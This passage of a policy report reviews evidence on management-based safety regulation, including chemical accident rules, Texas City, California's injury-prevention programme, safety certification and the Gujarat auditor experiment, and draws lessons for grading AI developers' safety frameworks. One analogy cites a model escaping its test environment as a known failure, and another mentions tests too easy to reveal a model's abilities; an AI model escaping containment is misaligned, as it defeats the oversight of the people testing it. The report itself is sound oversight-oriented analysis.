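| On-site injuries | 1,667 | 1,447 | −13% |
| Deaths | 32 | 47 | +47% |
| On-site property damage | $891 million | $825 million | −7% |

The fall in the number of accidents was statistically significant, but the changes in injuries, deaths and damage were not. Accidents that affected people or property outside the site didn't decline, although protecting the public was the main purpose of EPA's rule.

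Kleindorfer and colleagues point out that a 21% fall is close to the 25 percentage points that EPA credited to its own rule. This comparison is too favorable, because EPA measured those points against the number of accidents before either rule existed. If there were 100 accidents at that point, OSHA's rule should have cut them to 50 and EPA's rule to 25, so EPA expected its rule to halve the accidents that remained after OSHA's.

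OSHA's prediction is even harder to check, because without good data from before 1992, nobody can tell how many lives its standard saved. OSHA predicted that the standard would prevent 264 deaths a year, an 80% reduction, which implies about 330 deaths a year without the standard and 66 with it. But the sites in EPA's first filing reported 32 deaths in five years. Although the two rules don't cover exactly the same sites, the gap is so wide that OSHA's starting figure was probably far too high.

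The 21% fall may not be entirely real either. It was mostly a fall in accidents that injured workers, and firms may have become less strict about which injuries they counted. Changes in recording had affected injury figures before. After OSHA began enforcing its rules on injury records more strictly in 1985, the reported injury rate in organic chemicals rose by almost half in three years, probably because plants had become better at recording injuries rather than more dangerous.

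There are also reasons to think that the figures understate the benefits. Chemical production grew between the two filings, and the sites held larger amounts of dangerous substances, so a constant number of accidents would have been a small improvement. The total number of sites filing also fell, from 15,145 to 12,065. Some had reduced their stocks below the reporting threshold, and some water treatment plants had replaced chlorine gas with safer disinfectants. A site that got rid of its most dangerous chemical is a success for the rule, but it doesn't appear in a comparison of sites that filed twice. (Some sites may simply have failed to file.)

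The death counts show how much one accident can change the result. The second filing had 15 more deaths than the first, and the 2005 accident at BP's Texas City refinery alone killed 15 people. Kleindorfer and colleagues valued the changes in deaths, injuries and on-site damage and got a net loss of about $2.7 million a year, while complying with the rule cost about $23.4 million. If deaths had stayed level, the same calculation would have given a benefit of about $18.7 million, still less than the cost. The calculation leaves out the growth in production and any value the public gets from the information.

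These data support a modest claim at best. Reported accidents fell after EPA's rule took effect, but by less than the agency had hoped, and some of the fall may be due to changes in reporting. Bennear could compare plants under planning laws with plants elsewhere, but the accident rules applied nationwide, so there was no similar group of sites without them to use as a comparison.

### The belief in management systems

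The European Union emphasized management even more after a string of disasters. Its Seveso II Directive of 1996 required the operators of the most dangerous sites to show that they had a safety management system. European officials justified this by saying that management failures had contributed to more than 85% of the major accidents reported to them.

That figure shows that management problems are common at sites that have accidents, but not that they are more common there than elsewhere. Investigators look closely at a site that has just exploded, and they usually find missed inspections or poor training. If they looked as closely at sites that hadn't exploded, they might find the same failings at 85% of those too.

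*Predicting and Confirming the Effectiveness of Systems for Managing Low-Probability Chemical Process* (Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott, 2006) reports that analysts of European accident records found no clear fall in the rate or severity of major accidents over the 10 to 20 years before 2004. Rosenthal and colleagues say that either good management systems don't prevent major accidents or the rules didn't get firms to adopt good systems, and they believe the second explanation.

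Rosenthal and colleagues may well be right, but their explanation is hard to test. If people call a management system effective only when no accident happens, no accident can be evidence against management systems. A fair test would have to identify the effective systems in advance. Rosenthal and colleagues accept this, and note that neither EPA nor the EU wrote requirements that make it possible.

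### Everyday injuries and major accidents

A plant's record of ordinary injuries, such as falls, cuts and strained backs, might give early warning of an explosion. Many safety managers believe that a company careful enough to prevent these injuries will also prevent explosions. Others think the two have little in common. A worker can fall because of a moment's carelessness, whereas an explosion usually requires several layers of protection to fail, often over months. Explosions are also so rare that they barely affect a plant's injury rate.

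Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2007), in *Linking OII and RMP*Info Data*, tested the idea by matching OSHA injury records with EPA accident reports for 1,086 facilities from 1996 to 2000. Their first result was surprising, because facilities that had a serious chemical accident had 24% fewer everyday injuries than the others. An accident counted as serious if it caused death, evacuation, environmental damage or at least $100,000 of property damage.

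The likely explanation is that different industries have different dangers. Poultry plants have a lot of everyday injuries but relatively small amounts of dangerous chemicals. Petrochemical plants are the other way round. To allow for this, Elliott and colleagues gave each facility a hazard score:

Total hazard = the sum, over all its listed chemicals, of log₂(largest amount on site ÷ EPA's threshold amount)

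A plant with one chemical at four times its threshold and another at twice its threshold would score 2 + 1 = 3. The score rises by one point if the amount of one chemical doubles, or if the plant adds another chemical at twice its threshold.

Among facilities with similar hazard scores, Elliott and colleagues found no statistically significant link between everyday injuries and chemical accidents. They found weak evidence that facilities with more than 10 injuries a year per 100 workers were also more likely to have a chemical accident that injured someone. A low injury rate did not indicate that a facility was safe from major accidents.

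The study can't rule out a weak link. Only 53 of the facilities had a serious accident by the definition above, and 95 had an accident that caused injuries, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers also failed to match most of the facilities that seemed eligible, although the ones they matched looked similar to the rest. But a manager using the injury rate as evidence of process safety would need a strong link, and the data don't show one.

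### Texas City

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The refinery had by then been subject to OSHA's management rule for more than a decade and to EPA's for almost six years.

In 2007, an independent panel chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker reported on safety at BP's American refineries. In the passage that Elliott and colleagues quote, the panel found that BP had emphasised personal safety and greatly reduced injuries, but hadn't emphasised process safety. BP took the falling injury rate as a sign that its processes were safe too. This, together with a poor understanding of process safety, "created a false sense of confidence".

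Esso's gas plant at Longford, Australia, also had an excellent record on everyday injuries before explosions and fires in 1998 killed two workers and cut off Melbourne's gas supply for 19 days. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that firms pay attention to what they measure, so focusing on injuries that keep people off work can make firms complacent about larger dangers.

Two explosions at plants that looked safe can't prove a general rule, because people forget the safe-looking plants that didn't explode. The comparison of 1,086 facilities is better evidence, and it supports the same conclusion.

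BP misjudged the danger at Texas City by relying on a measure of results, though the accident is often cited as a warning about paperwork. Injuries had fallen, but they were a poor proxy for the risk of an explosion. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it steadily reduced everyday problems, such as false or offensive answers, and took this as evidence that its models wouldn't help someone make a weapon. A grader could also make it by replacing procedural criteria with a convenient measure of results.

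### Can an audit predict an accident?

Directly examining how plants are managed might reveal which ones are likely to explode, even if injury rates don't. Auditors could check whether a plant maintains its equipment on time, and workers could say in a confidential survey whether managers take safety seriously. A reliable test would be very useful to regulators, who can't inspect every site closely.

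Such tests can work for ordinary injuries. At one company with more than 50 facilities, researchers surveyed staff about things like managers' commitment to safety. Across 12 of the facilities, scores had a correlation of −0.87 with injury rates over three years, so facilities with better scores generally had lower injury rates. Workers' answers predicted injuries better than managers' answers.

Rosenthal and colleagues found no test with similar support for major chemical accidents, which they attribute to how rarely these accidents happen. The average site in EPA's programme had about three everyday injuries a year but only one reportable chemical accident in about 40 years. A researcher could compare a dozen sites on injuries within a few years, but most of those sites would have no chemical accidents to report in that time.

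Researchers in Europe tried out a management audit called PRIMA and a questionnaire on safety attitudes at six chemical sites in four countries. They thought the questionnaire was promising, but they found no robust link between the scores and the sites' records of leaks and lost-time injuries. They also judged those records to be of poor quality.

A study of offshore oil and gas installations, run with 13 companies, had more data but less consistent results. In the first year, a smaller share of workers reported accidents on installations where managers showed more commitment to safety. In the second year, that link was no longer significant, and dangerous incidents were more common on installations with higher scores for management commitment. The researchers thought the results supported their questionnaires overall, but they tested many scores against several outcomes, so some probably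 matched by chance. Deaths and major injuries were also too rare for them to report separate rates, so the study provides little evidence about disasters.

In the late 1990s an American engineering body, the Center for Chemical Process Safety, developed ProSmart, a more detailed tool for auditing process safety. Rosenthal and colleagues admired the idea, but few companies seemed to use it and nobody had shown that its scores predicted accidents.

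Rosenthal and colleagues proposed a better test, in which researchers would give the same survey to staff at 100 sites that had recently had an accident and 100 similar sites that hadn't. If the scores differed, the survey might be measuring something important. But people who have just lived through an explosion may judge their managers more harshly, so the proposal also included following the same sites for the next five years. At the average rate, the 200 sites would have about 25 accidents in that time, enough to reveal a strong predictor but probably not a weak one.

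Until a test of this kind succeeds, a good audit is evidence that a plant follows its procedures, but engineers must still judge whether those procedures make an explosion less likely. Their judgement can be sound without a statistical study, as when they conclude that a plant should maintain its pressure valves. But an overall audit score is no substitute for judging particular safeguards.

### The American rules in 2026

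EPA has changed direction on its rule several times. The agency tightened the rule in January 2017, repealed several major parts of the 2017 version in 2019, and tightened the rule again in March 2024, according to the Office of Management and Budget. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal published on 24 February, would remove or weaken many of the 2024 changes, including requirements for outside audits and for studies of safer technology.

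EPA wants to remove burdens where it has no "specific data" showing that the requirements reduce accidental releases. It expects this to save firms $235 million to $242 million a year. Nearly $170 million of that would come from no longer requiring some plants to adopt safer technology. Dropping the outside audits would save at most $7.5 million, so as with the states' planning laws, finding problems costs much less than fixing them.

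The argument about missing data is weaker than it looks, because the average site has one reportable accident in 40 years. A requirement less than two years old could hardly have produced clear results, however well it worked. But both agencies had been far too confident about the original rules, so EPA has some reason to ask for better evidence this time. With so little data, nobody can show that the 2024 requirements are useless either.

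Opponents of the proposal point to continuing harm. *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, by the environmental law group Earthjustice, counts more than 2,800 incidents and 113 deaths at covered sites since 2004. These figures are relevant to whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but they don't show how many of the incidents the 2024 requirements would have prevented.

In August the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule before the end of the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). On 24 September Earthjustice still described the change as a proposal.

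OSHA's standard has changed much less. In its 2017 *Process Safety Management Fact Sheet*, the Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, criticized how little American process safety rules had been reformed since the 1990s. The board wanted OSHA to cover oil and gas production and reactive chemicals, give workers the authority to stop unsafe work, and make plants consider safer designs. EPA's proposal would instead bring its rule back towards OSHA's existing standard.

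## What did management rules achieve in workplace health and safety?

Ordinary workplace injuries are far more common than chemical accidents, so researchers can compare thousands of employers. California inspectors also recorded which firms had no written safety programme and which had failed to train workers or investigate accidents. Their records are the best evidence available on whether lacking a document matters as much as neglecting the safety work itself.

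### From detailed rules to required programmes

Safety law traditionally relied on detailed rules about particular hazards, such as unguarded machines and slippery floors. A British committee led by Lord Robens criticised this approach in 1972, and Parliament responded in 1974 with a law that gave employers broad duties to protect people at work. British employers must now also assess the risks in their workplaces.

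In *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program*, a draft RAND study, Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues (2011) report that most of the European Union has moved in the same direction. Inspectors there spend more time checking how employers manage their risks and less looking for individual hazards. Mendeloff and colleagues warn that the system depends on trust, and that a firm that abuses that trust may get away with it for longer.

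In most American industries, OSHA kept enforcing rules about particular hazards. California kept those rules too, but in July 1991 it added a management-based rule that requires every employer in the state to write a safety programme and carry it out. The programme must name the people responsible and include ways to train workers, communicate with them, make sure they work safely, look for and correct hazards, and investigate injuries.

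OSHA (2012) later argued for such programmes nationwide, saying they "can dramatically reduce the number and severity of workplace injuries". Safety professionals mostly agree that the individual steps are sensible. But a firm may train its workers better when it chooses to than when the law requires it.

### A missing document and a missing practice

California's safety agency, Cal-OSHA, checks for the programme at almost every inspection and finds a violation in about a quarter of them. In about two thirds of those cases, the employer violated only the basic requirement to have a written programme and put it into effect. Senior officials told Mendeloff and colleagues that inspectors often just asked whether the employer had the document.

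Employers risked little by ignoring the rule. Cal-OSHA inspected 8,000 to 10,000 of more than 700,000 workplaces a year, and the median penalty for having no written programme was $140. The expected penalty for not planning, P1 in Coglianese and Lazer's model, was therefore less than $2 a year for an average workplace. Workplaces that Cal-OSHA inspected for the first time were no more likely to have a written programme after almost 20 years of the rule than at the start. But after Cal-OSHA cited a workplace, inspectors were much less likely to find another violation of the rule there.

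Mendeloff and colleagues first compared statewide figures and found that deaths at work didn't fall faster in California than in other states after 1991. A small effect could easily be missed in statewide figures, so they then examined individual workplaces in manufacturing, transport, utilities, wholesale trade and health care.

They first tested whether firms that broke the rule had worse safety records beforehand. They used insurance losses for 5,205 cases and reported injury rates for 2,708, adjusting for industry, size and type of inspection. Firms that had failed to train workers or investigate accidents had worse records than firms that complied, but firms that lacked the written programme had better records.

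Firms without a written programme may have better injury records because many are small, and small firms report a smaller share of their injuries. This is likelier than written programmes making workplaces more dangerous. More than half of the citations for a missing programme went to workplaces with fewer than 20 employees. Mendeloff and colleagues suspect underreporting but can't confirm it, because the same pattern appears in insurance data, which should be less affected by it. Firms without a written programme also broke about twice as many other safety rules, so their good injury records don't prove that they were safe.

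### What happened after a citation

A more direct test is whether a firm has fewer injuries after an inspector cites it for a violation and it presumably fixes the problem. Mendeloff and colleagues had suitable data on 475 workplaces where the inspection didn't follow an accident and 441 where it did. They analysed the two groups separately because a firm that has just had a serious accident may improve without an inspector's help.

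The table shows their results converted to percentages. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the citation had no effect.

| Reason for the citation | Change in injury rate, ordinary inspections | Change in injury rate, accident inspections |
|---|---|---|
| No written programme | +16% (p = 0.26) | +9% (p = 0.55) |
| Any specific failure, but not a missing programme | −20% (p = 0.07) | −10% (p = 0.31) |
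| Failure to investigate accidents | −24% (p = 0.38) | −7% (p = 0.83) |
| Failure to train workers | −36% (p = 0.08) | −24% (p = 0.07) |

The draft describes the 20% fall as 22% in some places and 26% in others. The study measured changes in the logarithm of injuries, and a change of −0.22 on that scale is a fall of about 20%. RAND's summary of the final report gives a fall of more than 20% over two years and reports that inspectors cited these specific failures in only about 5% of inspections.

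Firms therefore seem to have become safer when inspectors made them adopt a missing practice, but not when inspectors made them write a missing document. The evidence is only suggestive. The range implied by the p-value runs from a 37% fall to a 2% rise in injuries after a citation for a specific failure. For a missing document, it runs from an 11% fall to a 51% rise, so the study doesn't show that the document was useless. Another set of injury reports showed no effect of either kind of citation, but it lacked about a quarter of the reports employers should have filed.

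Some of the improvement could also be chance. Firms that failed to train workers tended to have bad records before the inspection, and a firm with an unusually bad year often has a better one next, whatever an inspector does. Fixing other hazards found on the same visit may also have made these firms safer, though firms without a written programme had plenty of other violations to fix too, and their injury rates didn't fall.

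John Mendeloff, who led the study, said, "We found the safety effects to be real, but not very large" (Medical Xpress, *Workplace safety program can reduce injuries if aggressively enforced, study finds*, 2012).

A voluntary programme in Pennsylvania produced a similar pattern. Firms joined by setting up safety committees that met the state's conditions. Liu, Burns and colleagues (2008), in *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program*, found that injuries fell no faster at these firms than at others. Among the firms that joined, though, injuries fell more at those that complied well than at those that complied poorly. The firms that complied well may have been improving for other reasons, but the average result shows that a regulator can infer little from membership alone.

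The RAND study left out construction, where research is more favourable to compulsory programmes. *The Impact of IIPP Policies on Statewide Injury Rates* compared states from 1982 to 2008 and estimated that these programmes cut construction injuries by 32% where few workers belonged to unions. The effect shrank as union membership rose, which makes sense because unions and employers probably already ran similar training together, leaving the rule less to add. The analysis tried to adjust for changes in how firms report injuries, but states that adopt these rules may differ in other ways as well.

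Mendeloff and colleagues suggest a way to enforce management rules without relying on paperwork. They propose that inspectors who find a dangerous machine ask managers how their safety programme allowed it. British inspectors do something similar with the employer's risk assessment. A grader of AI safety frameworks could likewise start with a known failure, such as a model escaping from its test environment, and ask which step of the framework should have prevented it.

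### Safer firms or firms made safer?

Companies can also hire an outside body to certify their safety management. The best-known standard was OHSAS 18001, the basis for today's ISO 45001. OHSAS 18001 required certain processes and procedures but no particular injury rate, so a certificate was much like a good procedural grade.

Certified firms may have fewer injuries because certification makes them safer, or because safer firms choose to get certified, which researchers call selection. Suppose workplaces that never get certified average 5 injuries a year per 100 workers, while similar workplaces average 4 before they get certified and 3.2 afterward. If the uncertified group's rate stays at 5, the final gap is 1.8 injuries, of which 1.0 comes from selection and 0.8 from certification.

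A customer who wants a safe supplier benefits from the whole gap, whatever its cause. A regulator considering compulsory certification can count on 0.8 at most, and perhaps less, because reluctant firms may put in less effort. Once every firm has a certificate, customers also can't use it to identify the safer firms.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations*, measured both parts with American data from 1995 to 2016. They paired each certified workplace with an uncertified one that seemed about equally likely to seek certification, then compared how injuries changed at each. The sample covered just over 1,300 certifications from ten certification bodies, according to *The Future in Focus*, a podcast from LRQA, a company that sells certification.

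Firms that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable firms. Certification then reduced injuries and illnesses by an estimated 20%, and those that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%. The evidence for both findings is good, but matching firms can only account for differences that researchers can observe. For example, a new manager who cares about safety might seek certification and also make other improvements, and the estimated effect of certification would include the effect of those improvements.

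A large Danish study found that workplaces that got certified were already safer, and that certification had no clear effect. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001* (Dyreborg and colleagues, 2024) compared certified workplaces with 12,297 similar ones that had no certified system. Two years before certification, the risk of a severe accident was already 14% lower at the workplaces that later got certified. Three years after certification, it was 15% lower, practically the same. The risk of reportable accidents in general didn't fall either.

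The two studies are hard to reconcile. They cover different countries and different kinds of injury, and the Danish estimates for severe accidents are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. Dyreborg and colleagues also acknowledge that certified workplaces may have improved before the comparison began. If firms make most of their changes while preparing for the certificate, researchers who start the comparison too late will mistake an effect of certification for selection.

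Certified workplaces seem to do more about safety. *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts* surveyed 4,202 Danish workplaces and found that those with a certified system reported more work on both management processes and specific preventive measures. But the workplaces were describing their own efforts, and a firm that has paid for a certificate may be inclined to make those efforts look good.

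A grade for an AI safety framework could be useful even if the framework itself changes nothing. If careful developers write better frameworks, a high grade may be a sign of a safer company. It would not be a reliable sign if a careless company could get the same grade by hiring a good writer. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, so readers can learn very little about a large developer from the fact that it has one.

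### Five stars for safety

South Africa has had something closer to a graded rubric. The National Occupational Safety Association (NOSA) awarded companies one to five stars after an audit that covered 72 elements with about 300 components. Unlike the graders of AI frameworks, NOSA's auditors visited the site. To earn five stars, a company needed both a score of at least 91% and a low rate of disabling injuries.

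Hedlund (2014), in *The relationship between the implementation of voluntary Five-Star occupational health and safety*, surveyed 399 manufacturers with NOSA ratings about deaths and permanently disabling injuries from 1997 to 1999, and got 234 usable replies. Hedlund chose these measures because companies can easily leave minor injuries out of their records.

| Rating | Deaths per 10,000 workers a year | Permanently disabling injuries per 10,000 workers a year |
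|---|---|---|
| All South African manufacturing | 1.28 | 18.15 |
| Three stars or fewer | 1.19 | 10.0 |
| Four stars | 1.50 | 3.75 |
| Five stars | 0.86 | 4.63 |
| Elite award above five stars | 0 | 2.43 |

Hedlund concludes that the stars are a "sound although imperfect" predictor of serious injury. The rated companies had about a quarter as many disabling injuries as expected from the national rate. The gap in deaths was much smaller, with 29 against an expected 37.6, and could have been due to chance.

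Even that gap comes largely from how the elite award works. A company that had had a death couldn't compete for the award, and a winner lost it if it no longer met the conditions, so it is unsurprising that companies with the award reported no deaths. Excluding them, the rated companies had 29 deaths, against about 32 expected. This comparison is a little unfair to NOSA, because it removes some of the best performers and because the national figures leave out contractors, while NOSA's include them. But the data are not good evidence that the audits prevented deaths.

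The disabling injuries are harder to explain away, but Hedlund had no control group, so safer companies may have been more likely to join, and companies with few stars were less likely to answer the survey. The stars also include each company's past injury rate, which could predict future injuries even if the audit of procedures added no predictive value. Hedlund's results don't separate these two parts of the score, which someone testing a rubric would want to do.

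Companies could also game the ratings. Hedlund describes one safety officer who hid the deaths of two contractors by letting the company's rating lapse, since auditors asked only about the past year. Most companies in the survey said they couldn't hide a sensitive problem from an auditor. Those that said they could tended to have worse attitudes to safety, but their ratings weren't significantly lower.

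Earlier research on a similar star system in South African gold mines had found no link between star ratings and accidents. By then most of the mines had four or five stars, so the ratings could hardly have distinguished between them. Graders of AI frameworks could face the same problem if companies learn to write documents that meet every criterion.

Reviews of the whole field haven't settled the matter. Hedlund reports that a 2007 review by Robson and colleagues found too little good evidence to recommend for or against voluntary safety management systems. After they excluded the weaker studies, only one compared changes in audit scores with changes in injuries or similar outcomes. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a broader review, found it unclear whether companies in a Spanish prevention programme had carried it out as intended. Without knowing that, researchers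 can't tell whether a disappointing result means that the programme doesn't work or that companies didn't follow it.

### What a random inspection achieves

A government that can't rely on documents or certificates can send inspectors, but the benefits of inspections are hard to measure. Inspectors often visit because of an accident or a complaint, so inspected workplaces differ from uninspected ones. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary comparisons of the two can give very inaccurate results, even when researchers match the workplaces carefully.

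Cal-OSHA unintentionally avoided this problem by choosing some workplaces for inspection at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that Cal-OSHA could have picked but didn't. Because the selection was random, a difference between the groups is much more likely to result from the inspections. None of the studies of certification or written programmes described above has this advantage.

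Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put firms out of business.

The 9% is an average over every workplace that got a random visit, including those where inspectors found nothing wrong, so it is not directly comparable to the 20% in the RAND and certification studies. RAND's figure applies only to firms that inspectors cited for specific failures in their programmes. If 5% of inspections lead to such citations and each citation cuts injuries at the cited firm by 20%, the citations would reduce injuries by only about 1% across all inspected workplaces.

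Most of the benefit of an inspection therefore probably came from something else, such as inspectors finding unguarded machines or managers preparing for another visit. The estimate is rough because the studies cover different workplaces, and an inspection may prompt a firm to train its staff even without a citation. It also doesn't compare management rules with inspections, since Cal-OSHA's inspectors enforced both the written programme and the detailed rules. But it suggests that a regulator who only read the programmes would lose much of the benefit.

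For AI, the nearest equivalent would be an outside team that could test a developer's models and safeguards at a time the developer didn't choose. If a regulator picked the developers or models at random, researchers could measure whether the tests helped, although with only a dozen developers that would take a long time.

### From injuries to disasters

These studies provide little evidence about disasters. The evidence that management rules work also tends to be weaker for more severe harms. Viswanathan and colleagues found fewer injuries overall after certification, but Dyreborg and colleagues found no further drop in severe accidents. South African companies with stars had far fewer disabling injuries but hardly fewer deaths. California's rule had no visible effect on deaths in the state. Some of this could be chance, since the numbers are small, but everyday injuries and explosions can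 also have quite different causes, as the records of American chemical plants showed.

The Robens committee noted in 1972 that figures based on time off work are unreliable because many things other than safety affect them, while figures for deaths and serious injuries are more reliable. But serious harm is rarer, so the more reliable figures take longer to collect.

Disasters are rarer still, and the known cases are discouraging. In 1995 a public inquiry into South African mining found that safety management systems had lost much of their credibility because very large disasters kept happening at mines with high star ratings. In 2012 a fire at a textile factory in Karachi killed at least 262 workers, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. Three weeks earlier the factory had received a certificate that was supposed to cover health and safety. Hedlund, who describes both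 cases, still thinks voluntary systems can reduce injuries overall, but doesn't think they can replace government enforcement. Like the explosions at Texas City and Longford, these cases can't prove a general rule, but they show that a workplace can get a good rating despite an obvious danger.

A record without disasters isn't much better as evidence. A statistical rule of thumb is that N years of observation without an event rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/N a year. South African companies with the elite award had no deaths in 45,918 worker-years, but the award excluded companies with deaths. Without that exclusion, the record would rule out a rate above 0.65 deaths per 10,000 workers a year, about half the national average.

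Suppose twelve AI developers with safety frameworks go five years without a catastrophe. Those 60 company-years would rule out only an annual risk above 3/60, or 5%, for each company. Few people would accept a risk anywhere near that high, but this record couldn't exclude it, however good the companies' grades were.

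## When does a written procedure change what a firm does?

California employers seem to have had fewer injuries after inspectors made them start training workers, but not after inspectors made them write a missing safety programme. Researchers who study organisations call this sort of gap "decoupling". A written policy can fail to change what staff do, or staff can follow it carefully without getting the intended result.

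### Policy, practice and results

Sociologists have written about the gap between policy and practice since the 1970s. Customers, investors, courts and regulators expect a large company to have a safety department, and a company without one looks negligent whatever its accident record. A company therefore benefits from creating the department even if the department does little, and it has a reason to avoid inspections that would reveal this. Outsiders often don't look closely, because accepting an organisation chart is easier than checking the department's work.

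This kind of decoupling isn't always deliberate. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews and found that companies under identical outside pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where a company didn't coordinate its response centrally, the gap could be intentional or unplanned. A fine might stop a company from pretending to follow its policy, but it would probably be less effective when departments understand the policy differently.

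A gap between practice and results, called means–ends decoupling, is harder to spot. The invented chicken plant would have this problem if the acid bath in its plan were too weak to kill Salmonella. Bromley and Powell (2012) argue in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* that this has become the more common and more consequential kind of decoupling, as organisations face growing pressure to match their practices to their policies.

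A perfect compliance record shows that a firm follows its policies, but the policies may still fail to achieve their purpose. This failure, called means–ends decoupling, is most likely where outsiders struggle to see what firms do, trace the effects, or measure the results. All three are hard when the harm is a catastrophe caused by an AI model.

Bromley and Powell expect organisations in this position to build increasingly complicated internal structures, reform themselves constantly, and often divert resources from their main goals. An AI developer would fit this description if its safety researchers spent their time documenting tests instead of improving them. Frequent new editions of a framework don't prove this, because a careful developer would also revise its plans as its models changed. The 2024 rubric gives credit for regular revision, but a grader would have to read what changed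 to know whether the developer had learned anything.

### Checking the controls

In the 1990s Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, argued that audits had spread to so many activities that auditors could no longer judge the work itself and instead checked the organisation's system for controlling it. At the chicken plant, such an auditor would read the log of acid readings without testing any chicken. This gives organisations a reason to put effort into producing good logs. Anthropic previously committed to this kind of audit, in which outside reviewers would assess "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

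Power's argument is plausible, but it is more a diagnosis than a measured trend. In an essay reconsidering his book *The Audit Society*, Power (2000) accepted that many of its claims needed more empirical support, and that researchers still had to show that the growth of auditing wasn't peculiar to Britain.

There are also good reasons to check the controls. Coglianese and Lazer write that planning, monitoring and clear procedures can matter a lot when harm comes from a breakdown in a complex system, or when prevention depends on many people and machines working together. An auditor who samples chicken learns about one day's production, whereas a sound system also protects people on days when no auditor visits. Coglianese and Lazer add that managers may comply better with their own company's rules because they find them more reasonable than the government's.

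This defence is strongest when someone has shown that the controls produce the result. Scientists can measure how much Salmonella an acid bath removes, so a complete log of the bath is useful evidence about the chicken's safety. Nobody had shown that overall audit scores predicted explosions at chemical plants. AI frameworks contain both sorts of control. A developer can measure how many dangerous requests a filter blocks, but would find it much harder to measure whether a risk committee makes a catastrophe less likely.

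Four conditions should make both kinds of decoupling less likely: the firm wants the result, inspectors can judge the plan, auditors don't depend on the firm they audit, and breaking the plan has serious consequences for the firm. The evidence for these conditions varies a lot in quality.

### Does the firm want the result or the certificate?

ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, shows how a firm can adopt a written procedure without changing what it does. A certified firm has to set environmental goals, assign responsibilities, monitor its progress and correct problems, but it chooses the goals itself. By 2014 more than 300,000 organisations were certified.

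Research on individual facilities found no significant overall difference in environmental performance between certified and uncertified ones. Certified facilities performed better than comparable uncertified ones only where they had implemented the standard well. Those facilities may have polluted less to begin with, so the comparison doesn't prove that the standard caused the difference. But it does show that outsiders could learn little from the certificate alone, because a firm that wanted it only for its reputation got the same certificate as a firm that used the standard to cut pollution.

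The American planning laws for toxic chemicals are probably the best test of what a firm's own interest can achieve. Plants under these laws cut their reported releases more than other plants did, although Massachusetts, for example, never required factories to carry out their plans.

Saving money may not explain all of this. Coglianese and Lazer also raise the possibility that managers tend to stop looking for improvements once things are good enough, and that a duty to plan makes them pay attention to a problem they had neglected. They leave the idea for future research. If it is right, a required framework could do some good even at an AI developer that already had every incentive to be careful, just by getting busy people to consider a risk.

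Self-interest does not always lead a firm to prevent harm, for example when nobody can trace food poisoning to one plant. Coglianese and Lazer note that the choice between styles of regulation only arises because firms' interests don't fully match the public's.

### Can the inspector judge the plan?

The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* advises regulators to consider whether they can secure compliance and whether firms can meet their obligations before choosing a type of rule. If either ability is missing and the regulator can't create it, the rule may not work.

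American meat inspection provides the best evidence for this condition, but that evidence is limited because the scientifically trained officers who found so many weak plans started with plants that showed signs of trouble. A better study would send both kinds of inspector to the same randomly chosen plants and compare their findings. It would also follow the plants afterwards, since finding a bad plan only helps if the plant then improves it.

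Scientific skill matters most for means–ends decoupling, where a firm follows every step of its plan but the plan is wrong. An AI developer would have this problem if its staff ran a test on schedule but the test was too easy to reveal what the model can do.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

The evidence on auditors is much stronger because it comes from a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which regulates about 20,000 industrial plants, to change who chose the auditors, who paid them, and who checked their work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports the results.

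Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollution in the plant's air emissions and waste water, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The system had impressive safeguards on paper:

- Audit teams needed four members with technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years.
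- A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.
- An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.
- A plant that didn't submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

A grader would probably have graded these rules highly. But each plant still chose and paid its own auditor, and judging by the prices, many auditors weren't doing the work. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors and plants said in interviews that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300.

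The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that fell under this part of the scheme. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a reformed audit in 2009 and 2010, which had four new features:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
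- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made backchecks at a sample of plants that had ordinary audits, so the researchers could compare both systems with independent measurements. The table shows the results for particulates, the fine solids and droplets that come out of a boiler's chimney. "Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

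| Particulate readings | In auditors' reports | In backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audits, within the limit | 93% | 41% |
| Ordinary audits, just below the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed audits, just below the limit | 39% | 14% |

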